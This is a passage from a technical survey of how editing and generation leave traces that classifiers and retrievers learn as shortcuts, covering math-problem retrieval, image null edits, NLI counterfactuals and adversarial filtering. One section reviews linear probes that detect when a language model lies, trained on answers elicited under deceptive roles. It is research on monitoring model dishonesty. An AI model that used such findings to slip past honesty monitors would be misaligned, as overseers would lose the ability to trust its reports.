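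### Two ways of rewriting a mathematics problem

In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on the task of searching for another version of a given mathematics problem. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each query, the model ranks all the documents by how close their lists are to the query's. Recall at rank 1 (R@1) is the percentage of queries for which the right document comes first.

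The benchmark MathNet-Retrieve has 15,000 competition problems as queries and 117,088 documents to search. For each query, the language model Gemini-3-flash wrote disguised versions of the problem, which keep the label "same problem", and some near-misses, which are small edits that turn it into a different problem and so flip the label to "different problem". The benchmark has easy, medium and hard tiers, depending on how heavily the right document is disguised.

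The researchers made two training sets of 6,145 rows from the same pool of source problems. Each row has a problem, an equivalent version and usually some near-misses.

- For the verified set, a computer algebra system renamed variables, rearranged equations or reversed inequalities, and checked that the problem stayed the same. To make near-misses, it changed a constant, exponent or operator and found a numerical counterexample to prove that the problem had changed.
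- For the recipe set, the language model Qwen3-32B wrote everything, using the prompt that the benchmark's makers had published. The same model then judged which pairs to keep, and accepted 96% of the equivalent versions.

The same small embedding model was trained eight times on each set, with a different random seed each time. On the easy tier, average R@1 was 17.1% with verified pairs and 62.4% with recipe pairs. The untrained model scored 8.3%.

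Other factors explain little of the gap. The recipe set had 1.7 times as many near-misses per row, which meant more training steps. A verified set with the same number of near-misses scored 16.6%, so the extra training wasn't the cause. About a third of the rows in each set contained the text of a benchmark query. Habibullah and colleagues attribute 1.2 points of the gap to this leak, and the gap was still 43 to 44 points when they retrained without those rows.

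### Where the 45 points come from

The computer algebra system kept most of each problem's wording, while Qwen3-32B rewrote it. The gap could therefore come from deeper paraphrasing, from something common to language models' writing, or from the benchmark's particular prompt. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained more models on equivalent versions from other writers. In the table, overlap is the share of three-character sequences that a problem and its equivalent version have in common.

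| Writer of the equivalent versions | Near-misses | Overlap | Easy-tier R@1 | Gain over verified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer algebra | Verified | 0.87 | 17.1 | – |
| Machine translation, out and back | Verified | 0.78 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, rewriting for a survey | Verified | 0.47 | 39.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, rewriting for a new audience | Verified | 0.42 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, benchmark's prompt | Verified | 0.46 | 50.3 | 33.2 |
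| Qwen3-32B, benchmark's prompt | Same prompt | 0.46 | 62.4 | 45.3 |

The two prompts unrelated to the benchmark recovered 22 and 30 of the 45 points, or half to two-thirds. Back-translation recovered less than 2, which suggests that paraphrasing alone isn't enough, although it changed the text much less than Qwen3-32B did. Translating through three languages reduced the overlap to 0.64 and R@1 to 12.9%, but it also added errors. Deep paraphrasing by a person might have worked as well as deep paraphrasing by a language model.

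Habibullah and colleagues attribute the remaining 15 to 25 points to the benchmark's own prompt. Their results suggest that this share depends heavily on the near-misses. With verified near-misses throughout, equivalent versions from the benchmark's prompt did only 3 points better than those written for a new audience, but with near-misses from the benchmark's prompt throughout, the difference was 25 points. The prompt's wording doesn't seem to matter. Two paraphrases of the prompt scored about 68%, compared with 62% for the original.

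### Problems that no generator wrote

For a natural test, the researchers looked for olympiad problems that several countries had printed in their own languages. They found 754 pairs of duplicates, estimated that 85% to 90% were genuine, and used 393 of the problems as queries. A second test used 125 queries whose match was a reworded reprint in the same language. The table gives R@1 in per cent. The "new audience" model was trained on rewrites for a new audience with verified near-misses.

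| Test | Untrained | Verified | New audience | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, easy tier | 8.3 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 62.4 |
| Benchmark, medium tier | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Benchmark, hard tier | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Duplicates in another language | 84.7 | 56.5 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| Reprints in the same language | 62.4 | 51.3 | 39.2 | 46.3 |

On duplicates in other languages, the recipe model's lead over the verified model shrank to under ten points, and both did much worse than the untrained model. Someone who compared only the two trained models might have wrongly concluded that training on the recipe pairs had taught the model a useful skill.

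The difference-in-differences measures how much of the lead disappears on natural material. It is the lead on the generated test minus the lead on the natural one:

(62.38 − 17.05) − (66.26 − 56.52) = 45.33 − 9.74 = 35.59 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 29.5 to 41.5. An advantage that adds the same number of points on both tests cancels out, leaving only the part specific to the generated test. But a point may not mean the same on a test where scores range from 17% to 62% as on one where they range from 57% to 66%. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using two other scales, log-odds and the share of errors removed. The result was positive for every seed on all three scales, but the share of the lead that failed to carry over varied from 60% to 80%.

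Both training sets were in English, so some of the harm on foreign-language duplicates could be a loss of cross-language ability. On the same-language reprints, which avoid this problem, the recipe model scored 5 points below the verified one, making the difference-in-differences 50 points. The test is too small to reliably detect differences between models of less than about 12 points, so the 5-point deficit may be chance, but a 45-point lead would have been obvious.

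The evidence that the benchmark's own prompt is at fault, rather than language-model writing in general, is weaker. The recipe model was 12 points behind the "new audience" model on foreign-language duplicates but 7 points ahead on same-language reprints, a difference that could be due to chance.

The natural tests also lack near-misses, which are the main obstacle on the benchmark. The untrained model ranked the right document first for 8% of easy-tier queries but in the top five for 79%. If we count any place in the top five as a success, the recipe model leads the verified one by 7.3 points on the easy tier and 7.5 on foreign-language duplicates. The whole difference-in-differences therefore comes from how often each model ranks the right document first, which usually requires ranking the disguised version above the near-misses. Some of the lead that disappears on natural material could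 be a real skill that the natural tests don't measure.

The researchers checked this on 1,107 other problems, using computer algebra to generate both the equivalent versions and the near-misses. The recipe model scored 60%, the "new audience" model 54% and the untrained model 11%, so training on recipe pairs did teach some ability to reject near-misses. The verified model scored 97%, but its training pairs came from the same procedure as the test problems. A fairer natural test would include wrong answers as tempting as those in the generated test.

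### Whether the models follow the writer's style

Habibullah and colleagues tested whether rewriting leaves a trace in the text by training a simple classifier to tell human-written problems from rewrites by Qwen3-32B, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its AUC was 0.880 on held-out problems, where guessing would give 0.5. It also distinguished human-written problems from the benchmark's disguised versions, which Gemini-3-flash wrote, with an AUC of 0.804, although its training data included no text by that model. The strongest signs of a rewrite included textbook words such as "determine", "let" and "suppose", while "we", "find" and "which" indicated human writing.

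Nearly two-thirds of the human-written problems began with the heading "Problem:", left over from scanning, but almost none of the rewrites did, so the researchers had to remove it first. With that heading and some image placeholders left in, the AUC rose to 0.969, but the classifier did worse on Gemini's text. A dataset builder who runs a similar test could easily mistake a formatting clue like this for a distinctive writing style.

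In the benchmark, style also helps predict which answer is right. The classifier distinguished disguised versions from near-misses with an AUC of 0.750, without seeing the query. Gemini wrote both, but near-misses keep most of the original human wording.

The researchers then measured the rank correlation between each embedding model's similarity scores and the classifier's style scores across all the documents. It was 0.171 for the recipe model, −0.019 for the verified model and −0.061 for the untrained one. The recipe model's correlation was higher than the verified model's on 94% of queries. Part of the recipe model's correlation could come from its training to rank disguised versions above near-misses. But it was still 0.093 among disguised versions alone and 0.086 among near-misses alone, so the model seems to give somewhat higher scores to text in that style.

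This preference explains little of the benchmark results. The "new audience" model recovered 30 of the 45 points on the easy tier with a style correlation of only 0.025. The best model on the hard tier was trained on both rewrites for a new audience and near-misses from the benchmark's prompt. Its R@1 was 27%, nearly three times the recipe model's, but its style correlation was 0.050. The recipe model got 1,401 hard-tier queries right that the verified model got wrong, and the correct documents for these queries were no more machine-like than the rest.

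Scores on the hard tier seem to depend on a different feature of the pairs. Training on rewrites for a new audience gave an R@1 of 0.04% without near-misses and 10.3% with verified near-misses. Training on near-misses alongside barely changed equivalent versions gave at most 0.2%. Habibullah and colleagues conclude that models do better on this tier when trained on a heavily rewritten correct version alongside a slightly edited wrong one.

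A model could learn from such pairs to prefer the candidate that differs more from the query. This would also explain why the best hard-tier model scored only 31% on the computer-algebra test, where right and wrong versions are both small edits, while the same model trained without near-misses scored 42%. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, label-preserving edits that are consistently larger than label-changing ones can create a shortcut even when the editor has no recognisable style.

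### Gains that carried over, and gains that didn't

Training a model on pairs made the same way as a benchmark's doesn't always harm it. MELD is a benchmark of 270 pairs of mathematical statements, each pair written in the language of two different subfields. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them and people edited them. MELD's makers hadn't published the prompt, so Habibullah and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from its description and had Qwen3-32B write 3,150 training rows. Training on these more than tripled R@1 on MELD, a gain of 27 points. It also raised R@1 on foreign-language duplicates from 85% to 91% and left R@1 on same-language reprints almost unchanged. With a reworded prompt, 80% of the gain on MELD remained, so the researchers credit most of it to learning the task itself. The improvement on duplicates doesn't prove this, because duplicates test a different skill.

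A comparison on ordinary text found a clearer preference for the writer of the training text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) trained each of four embedding models to find passages that answer questions, once on human-written passages and once on Llama-2 rewrites of the same passages. For the test, they mixed both versions of every passage and recorded which version of the right passage came first. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the human version came first, followed by the percentage for the Llama-2 version.

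| Embedding model | Trained on human passages | Trained on Llama-2 passages |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 24.2 / 15.5 | 19.2 / 20.3 |
| Contriever | 41.7 / 14.6 | 22.1 / 36.7 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | 20.1 / 12.5 | 31.2 / 26.6 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | 17.8 / 12.8 | 15.7 / 16.3 |

Training on Llama-2's passages shifted all four models' preferences towards Llama-2's versions, though one model still preferred the human ones. The same happened on a smaller collection of scientific claims. But on that collection, three of the four models favoured Llama-2's versions even after training on human text, so a preference for machine-written text doesn't prove that a model learned it from machine-written training data.

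Human-written data can also train models to prefer machine-like text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. Passages marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model than the rest, and their words were slightly more specific. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. When the researchers trained three embedding models on MS MARCO, the models' preferences generally shifted towards machine-written text.

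Predictability alone is a poor explanation. Its correlation with five models' scores ranged from −0.021 to −0.033, and Xion and Nejdl found that their models preferred the more predictable of two versions only about half the time. Both results support including a model trained on human-written pairs in any comparison of writers.

### What applies to classifiers

The design works equally well for classifiers if held-out edited pairs replace the generated benchmark and a natural test set replaces the duplicates. The 2019 film-review experiment fits this pattern, since BERT trained only on revised reviews did better on other revised reviews than on original ones.

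The gaps found in search models probably differ in size from those in classifiers. A tiny change in score can change which of two similar documents a search ranks first, but it changes a classifier's answer only if the score crosses a threshold. A search model can also favour a writing style for every query, while a classifier can use style on its own only if the style predicts the label, which editing in both directions can prevent.

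### Lie detectors trained on different pairs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight earlier lie detectors that differ mainly in their training pairs. Each detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is true.

The researchers asked three language models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 answers, and the false ones came from the roles. A probe could succeed just by recognising the role instruction, so in a second test the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after that instruction.

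They also tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. In one example, the instructions require an answer in square brackets, and the question is "What is 7+6?" The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually rates the false answer as more truthful.

| Training pairs | Each answer after its own instruction | Both after the role instruction | Truth against obedience |
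|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers under an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Plain statements, plus true answers that disobey an instruction | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

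The first two probes were trained on pairs in which the instruction revealed the label, and they did worse than chance when both answers followed the same instruction. The next two had no such clue in training, and their performance barely changed. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many probes had learned features that only accompanied truth in their training data, such as whether an answer followed instructions or how likely the model was to give it.

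The comparison between probes isn't fully controlled, because they also read the model's activity at different points in the text. In one case, with the same training statements, moving the reading point from the last word of the statement to the end of the answer raised the AUC on the shared-instruction test from 0.607 to 0.898.

The last two rows of the table give better evidence because those probes read the same point and were trained on statements about the same two topics. The only change was to add questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No", even when the correct answer was "Yes". Both answers were included and labelled by their truth. Adding these questions raised the AUC on the shared-instruction test from 0.885 to 0.975. The perfect score on the obedience test is less surprising, since the new examples reverse the same link.

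The researchers' three tests for misleading clues must miss some of them. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three, including the obedience test, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the role instruction.

Editing did not create the clues in these pairs. In the first row of the table, the same factual statements follow both instructions, so the clue comes from the instruction, not from the wording of the statements. It would remain if a different person or model had written them, so swapping writers, as in the mathematics experiment, would neither reveal nor remove it. A null edit wouldn't reveal it either, because the editor leaves no mark that distinguishes the two labels.

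Pairs written under instructions can also contain an editing trace. In one of the researchers' test pairs, the true answer about the Moon landing mentions "expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist's begins "It's obvious that". This difference in wording remains when both answers are placed after the same instruction, so a probe trained on such answers could still rely on it.

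## Making pairs in which the trace says nothing about the label

Dataset builders can rarely delete an editing trace they find. It is usually easier to add the same trace to examples of each label, so that recognising it no longer helps a classifier predict the label.

In the two-way cow example, the background matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 originals. After the editor added flipped copies, with the cow removed or inserted, a rule that combined background and trace was also right 90% of the time. The table shows how accurate the best rule based on background and trace would be with other training sets, if every edit left the same trace.

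| Training set | Pictures | Accuracy without looking for cows |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and flipped copies | 2,000 | 90% |
| Null-edited originals and flipped copies | 2,000 | 50% |
| Originals, label-preserving copies and flipped copies | 3,000 | 63% |
| Label-preserving copies and flipped copies | 2,000 | 50% |

In the second row, the builder replaces every original with a null edit, so all 2,000 pictures have the trace. The classifier therefore can't use the trace to predict the label, and grass appears equally often with and without a cow.

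In the third row, the builder keeps the originals and adds a copy of each with a harmless change, such as a repainted fence post. The 2,000 edited pictures are balanced, but the originals are still biased. A classifier can use the background to label the originals and guess on the edited pictures, which gives 900 + 1,000 right answers out of 3,000, or about 63%. Dropping the originals lowers this to 50%.

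That leaves no natural pictures in the training set, although the classifier will see only natural pictures in use. The builder can keep some if each combination of label and background has the same number. Here that means 50 of each, or 200 in all, and the best rule still scores 50%.

### Null edits for images

If the image editor uses latent diffusion, the simplest null edit is an autoencoder round trip. Sundara Rajan and colleagues made their training copies this way, and estimate that it takes a tenth of the compute of earlier methods, which generate whole pictures.

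The autoencoder has to be exactly the one in the editor. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested this by relying on the fact that a picture that has already been through an autoencoder changes very little when passed through it again. For each generator, Pandey passed 200 generated pictures and 200 real photographs through several autoencoders and used a pretrained vision network to measure how much each picture changed. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the real photographs as generated, the method found 94% to 100% of the pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's own decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical one.

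The official repository for SDXL contains two versions of its autoencoder whose weights differ only slightly, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. Pandey's measure identified 7% of the SDXL pictures with one version and all of them with the other. The measure involved no training, so it doesn't show how well a trained classifier could tell the two versions' marks apart. But a builder who used the wrong version might give the originals one mark and the edited copies another.

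Blurring the originals is a poor substitute because it reproduces the loss of detail but not the decoder's trace. Pandey blurred photographs until they had lost as much detail as their round-trip copies. The vision network separated the round-trip copies from the originals almost perfectly, but it rated the blurred photographs as less like generated pictures than the originals.

Networks still learn lost detail as a cue. Pandey trained a detector on photographs and their round-trip copies, and added blurred photographs labelled as real. Without the blurred photographs, the detector's false-alarm rate on slightly degraded real pictures rose from 5.0% to 29.8%. A cow classifier trained on untouched originals and edited copies could pick up the same cue.

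Image size and compression can also reveal the label. In Chameleon, a benchmark for detecting generated images, every real picture is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is, so width alone identifies the real ones. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), the editor Qwen-Image-3.0 returned every picture as a square of 1,024 pixels. Anyone building a dataset with this editor should resize the originals in the same way before training. Pandey also saved each photograph, its round-trip copy and its blurred copy at the same randomly chosen JPEG quality, so that compression would carry no information about the label.

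A builder who can use the editor only through a company's interface can't run its autoencoder separately, but can ask the editor to return the picture unchanged, as in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*. This null edit takes as much time and money as a real edit. The Qwen-Image-3.0 edits took 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan for 5,079 attempts, of which 4,396 succeeded. At that rate, null edits of the 1,000 cow photographs would take just over three hours and cost about 127 yuan.

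The larger problem may be that null edits lose information. *Stay-Positive* (2025) notes that autoencoders that store four numbers per position struggle to reproduce fine detail such as lettering, while those that store 16 can reproduce it. If the target concept depends on a small detail, null edits made with a four-number autoencoder could erase it. The loss seems small for larger objects. When Hirota and colleagues trained models only on inpainted pictures, object recognition hardly suffered and the models barely reacted to inpainting.

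### How a null edit can differ from a real one

A round trip reproduces the decoder's mark but not any mark the generator leaves in new content. Pandey trained classifiers on wholly generated pictures and then tested them on round-trip copies of real photographs. The classifiers flagged only 15% to 25% of the copies, so they must have relied mostly on something a round trip doesn't produce. A local edit contains less generated content than a whole picture, but a classifier could still use that content to tell a real edit from a null one.

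The earlier formula for the combined rule applies to the cow example, with *q* now the accuracy with which a classifier tells null edits from real ones. If the background is right 90% of the time, the rule's accuracy is ½ + 0.8(*q* − ½), which is 58% when *q* is 60% and 70% when *q* is 75%. A builder can estimate *q* by training a detector to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

Null edits don't help if inserting a cow leaves a different mark from removing one. A model can still identify the label of every flipped copy from its mark and use the background to predict the labels of the null edits, so the score stays at the 95% calculated earlier.

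### Null edits for text

For text, the corresponding step is to have the same language model rewrite the original without changing its label. The prompt should differ as little as possible from the one for real edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* includes a suitable prompt for minimally changing the premise so that its relation to the hypothesis matches a target label. If the builder set the target to the pair's existing label, the same prompt would become one for a label-preserving edit.

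A model that gets this request may return the text unchanged, because the label is already right, or rewrite far more than it would in a real edit. Either response creates a new difference between these rewrites and real edits. The builder can count the changed words in each rewrite, then keep equal numbers of the two kinds among the large changes and among the small ones.

Using another tool for the null edits, such as back-translation, is riskier because it would leave that tool's traces on texts with one label and the editor's traces on texts with the other. Double rewriting, as in the test of reward models described earlier, keeps the same editor but requires two rewrites per original.

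The evidence for all this is thin. In the closest experiment, Kamath and colleagues added meaning-preserving edits to the training captions, but they used different systems for the harmful and harmless edits and kept the original captions.

### Matching the kind of edit

When the mark depends on the direction of the edit, the builder needs both insertions and removals that don't change the label. In the cow example, each photograph with a cow would get two copies, one with the cow removed and one with some other object removed. Each photograph without a cow would also get two, one with a cow inserted and one with something else inserted. The builder then leaves out the originals.

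Of the pictures with a removal mark, 500 now have a cow and 500 don't, and both groups have the same backgrounds because they come from the same photographs. The same is true of the pictures with an insertion mark, so a rule that uses only marks and backgrounds can't be more than 50% accurate.

This design needs twice as many edits, and some photographs have no second object that an editor can remove cleanly. In the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, a model looked for a small removable object in each picture, and an editor took it out. Only 36% of 8,000 candidates from one collection and 41% of 6,000 from another passed the automatic filters.

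The second object can also become a shortcut. If the harmless insertion is always a sheep, a sheep means there is no cow. Choosing from many objects weakens this link because each appears in only a few pictures.

The size of the repainted area can also be a cue. Removing a cow repaints a larger area than removing a fence post, so a large repainted area would suggest that a cow had been there. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, dealt with a similar problem when they measured how strongly vision models respond to small changes of meaning. For each of 2,084 edited pictures, they made a control that changed the colours in the same region by the same average amount. They counted a model's response as strong only if it was more than twice the response to the control.

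They used these controls for analysis, but a training set would need controls made by the editor itself. The builder could ask the editor to replace the cow with a different cow, which changes roughly the same area and keeps the label. But generated grass would still appear only where a cow had been, so this edit works best alongside harmless removals.

### Varying the editor

A builder can use many editors instead of spreading one trace evenly, so that no single trace is common. In the best-known test of this idea, which predates current image generators, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (*Cut, Paste and Learn*, 2017) trained a detector to find particular household products, such as a certain brand of rice, in photographs of kitchens. They made the training pictures by cutting the products out of photographs and pasting them onto other scenes.

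Plain pasting leaves a sharp edge around each product. The researchers argued that the detector learns to look for that edge and neglects the product's appearance. They therefore made copies of each scene that differed only in how the edges were blended. A detector trained on the same bottle in the same place with different edges gains less from relying on any one kind of edge.

Two later groups repeated the comparison. Kassel and Werman (2021), in *DeePaste*, used the same products and test photographs, and added a method that fills the seam with an inpainting model. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture*, used 100 new objects and harder test scenes. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. In all three columns,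 a detection is correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Pasting method | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pasting | 65.9 | 65.2 | 24.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 | 69.8 | 27.1 |
| Motion blur | – | – | 27.6 |
| Box blur | – | – | 27.5 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 | 59.2 | – |
| Inpainted seam | – | 73.7 | – |
| Several methods, different scenes | 72.4 | – | – |
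| Several methods, identical scenes | 73.7 | 73.9 | 29.1 |
| Several methods and inpainted seams, identical scenes | – | 77.8 | – |

Variety scored about 8 points higher than plain pasting in the first two studies and 4 points higher in the third. On Shen and colleagues' main measure, which also requires more exact boxes, the score rose from 16.5 to 19.4. Extra training pictures don't explain that gain, because 30,000 pictures worked slightly less well than 5,000 in their tests. In the first study, mixing the methods produced most of the improvement, and making the scenes identical added only 1.3 points.

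These gains were all measured on real photographs. They don't prove that the detectors had been relying on edges, because none of the researchers tested a detector on pasted edges with no product inside. Blending also changes how the products look. Poisson blending smooths the edge and adjusts the lighting, yet it did worse than plain pasting, and Kassel and Werman observed that it often hides large parts of the object.

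Even with varied blending, every blended edge in the training pictures surrounded a product. A detector could still use unnatural edges to find products, though not to identify them. Dwibedi and colleagues addressed this with label-preserving edits, also pasting in objects that the detector was not supposed to find. Average precision rose from 73.7 to 76.2, although it fell by more than 10 points for one product, a sauce. The extra objects also made the scenes more cluttered, which may account for some of the gain.

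In the two-way cow example, using several editors would leave the counts unchanged, because every trace would still appear only on flipped copies. Varying the editors helps only by making edits harder to recognise. If it reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising edits from 95% to 75%, the combined rule's accuracy would fall from 86% to 70%.

Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment for text, and the earlier results are discouraging. Sun and colleagues got little variety from changing the sampling settings, Habibullah and colleagues found that rewording a prompt didn't weaken its effect, and different models produce many of the same patterns. Combining human editors, templates and language models might provide more variety than using several language models.

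Each editor also has to handle the same mix of labels and directions. If one model made all the insertions and another all the removals, a classifier could label every copy correctly by identifying which model edited it.

### Restoring what the edit should not have touched

Pasting the original pixels back outside the edited region removes the trace there completely. The builder needs to know where the edit is, which is a problem when the editor takes an instruction but no mask. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes using one model to locate the object named in the instruction and another to trace its outline. Both models work on the edited picture if the object was added, and on the original if it was removed.

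The same study checks that most of the change falls inside this outline, and allows for editors that slightly shift or distort the whole picture. If the picture has shifted, the two versions have to be aligned before any pasting, or the join will show. The outline should also include shadows and reflections, because a cow's shadow on empty grass would be a reliable sign that an editor had removed the cow.

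A picture can pass a check of this kind even if the object's surroundings have changed. The study of chain-of-thought faithfulness rejects a picture if more than 20% of its pixels have changed, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the object. A filter like this has to ignore the faint changes that decoding makes everywhere, or it would reject every picture, but a network can learn those changes.

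Nebioglu and colleagues found that restoration also leaves a weaker trace in the new content and at its border. The builder can reduce what is left by adding a null edit of the same region to each original. To do this, the builder takes the region from a round-trip copy and pastes it into the untouched photograph. Both twins then have a decoded patch with a border, and the remaining difference is in the generated content.

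### Keeping one part of the input the same

In tasks with two inputs, the builder can edit one and leave the other alone. The 2025 inference study did this with SNLI. It looked for pairs of neighbouring words that gave away the label in the hypothesis, and ranked each pair *w* for each label *l* by

log count(*w*, *l*) × log(*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*)).

The first factor favours common phrases, and the second favours phrases that strongly predict the label. The phrase "nobody is" ranked first for contradictions. The study then took 14,631 training examples that contained high-ranking phrases and used the language model gpt-5-mini to edit each premise so that the label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. Two models judged each result, and the study kept an edit only if both approved it.

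Each hypothesis now appears with two different labels. The share of contradictions among hypotheses with "nobody is" fell from 100% in the original training data to 50% in the test pairs. A model that reads only the hypothesis gives the same answer to both examples in a pair, so it can't get both right, and its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Such a model was right on 49.3% of the test examples. These figures confirm that the hypothesis alone is no longer enough to predict the label, but they would be the same however many clues to the label the new premises contained.

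The clue can move to the premise in at least three ways. The study sometimes turned neutral examples into entailments or contradictions but never the reverse, so no edited premise is labelled "neutral". Recognising gpt-5-mini's writing would therefore rule out one of the three labels.

The combined rule also applies here, with the phrase in the hypothesis taking the place of the grass. "Nobody is" indicated contradiction in the original pairs, and the editor turned all the contradictions into entailments. A model that recognised edited premises could label every pair with this phrase correctly without comparing the sentences.

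The third possible clue is word overlap between the two sentences. To make a premise entail "A tall human standing", gpt-5-mini changed "man" to "tall man". The prompt's instruction to confirm the hypothesis's details explicitly encourages such edits. Shared words could then signal entailment, as they already do in SNLI. The study reports no premise-only test, and such a test would miss this clue because it involves both sentences.

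After training on the pairs, the classifier got both answers right on 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. But the same model had edited the test premises with the same prompt, so a classifier that had learned any of these clues would also have improved. On ordinary SNLI examples, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%, even with ordinary examples mixed into the training. Rewriting the original premises with the same prompt would address the first two problems, provided some of the edits also turned other labels into "neutral".

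### Why filtering doesn't remove a universal trace

The controls so far add or change examples. Adversarial filtering deletes them. The usual method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of questions about pronouns. It works like this:

1. A language model turns each example into an embedding. For *WinoGrande*, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 6,000 of their 53,000 examples, which they then discarded.
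2. The program trains many linear classifiers, each on a different random sample of the embeddings, and has each one predict the labels of the examples outside its sample.
3. Each example gets a score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. The program deletes a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples above a threshold, and repeats the process until too few examples qualify.

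*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) used a simpler version for questions about the order of events, with 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. The reasoning is that if a simple model can predict an example's label, the example probably contains an artifact. The dataset builder doesn't need to know what the artifact is, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents this as the method's main advantage over techniques that target known biases.

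But a filter can only delete examples, and sometimes the collection lacks the ones needed to break the link between trace and label. With one-way editing, every edited picture lacks a cow, so the trace still predicts the label perfectly in whatever pictures the filter leaves. If the collection also has unedited pictures without cows, the filter could break the link by deleting every edited picture, but that would waste the edits.

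With two-way editing, the necessary pictures exist, but the filter may not detect the problem, because a linear classifier can't use the combined rule unless the embedding already represents the combination of background and trace. If it does, the filter has to delete 1,600 of the 2,000 pictures, or 80% of the data, to reduce the rule's accuracy to 50%, because the rule is wrong for only 200 of them.

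High scores can also come from the target concept. Modern image embeddings represent cows well, so a linear classifier will label a large, clear cow correctly without any shortcut, and the filter will delete that picture. It may also break up minimal pairs by deleting one image and keeping the other.

Filtering is better suited to traces that appear in only some edits. GPT-4 put "swimming in a pool" in about a fifth of its contradictions, so deleting many of those examples would make the phrase less predictive of the label and leave most of the data intact.

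### The controls compared

| Control | What it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null edits in place of all originals | A trace that is the same in every edit | One extra pass per original; loss of fine detail; few or no natural examples left | Moderate for images, from models trained only on inpainted pictures; little for text |
| Label-preserving edits of the same kind, without the originals | Different marks from insertion and removal | Twice as many edits; many pictures have no suitable second object | Exact in the worked example; indirect in experiments |
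| Several editors, each used equally for both labels | Habits of a single editor | More tools to run and check | Three consistent experiments with pasted objects; none found for text |
| Original pixels restored outside the edit | The trace outside the edited region | A mask and careful alignment | Strong outside the region, but a weaker trace remains inside |
| The same size and compression for all pictures | Clues from file handling | Very low | Strong, since Pandey found a benchmark that width alone can solve |
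| One part of the input kept the same | Clues in that part alone | Fewer possible edits | Certain for that part; untested for the edited part |
| Adversarial filtering | Clues found in only some of the examples | Possibly most of the data, including clear examples of the concept | Cannot work for a trace in every one-way edit |

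## Training methods that limit reliance on the trace

The controls described so far change the training data. If the pairs already exist, a builder can still change how the classifier learns from them or how people query it after training.

### Synthetic pictures first, real ones second

One option is to use edited and unedited examples in separate phases of training, so that the network never has to fit both at once. Qraitem and colleagues designed such a method, From Fake to Real, to get round their theorem about mixing the two:

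1. An image generator makes equally many pictures for every combination of label and bias group, and the network trains on these alone. All of them carry the generator's trace, so the trace can't tell the labels apart.
2. Training continues on real pictures alone, none of which have the trace.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets. The network had to recognise smiling in CelebA-HQ, where the misleading cue was gender, and gender in UTK-Face, where the cue was age. SpuCo Animals contains big and small dogs and two kinds of bird, and the cue was the background. The researchers dropped real pictures from the rarer groups so that the cue matched the label in 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of cases (SpuCo Animals starts at 95%).

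They compared two ways of mixing real and synthetic data. Uniform balancing generates pictures only for underrepresented groups, and additive balancing adds a balanced synthetic set to the biased real one. Every method used the same number of synthetic pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the bias levels for UTK-Face and SpuCo Animals.

| Collection and network | Uniform balancing | Additive balancing | Two steps |
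|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, vision transformer | 64.9 | 60.1 | 82.8 |
| UTK-Face, ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 40.2 | 56.2 |
| SpuCo Animals, ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 48.9 | 72.6 |

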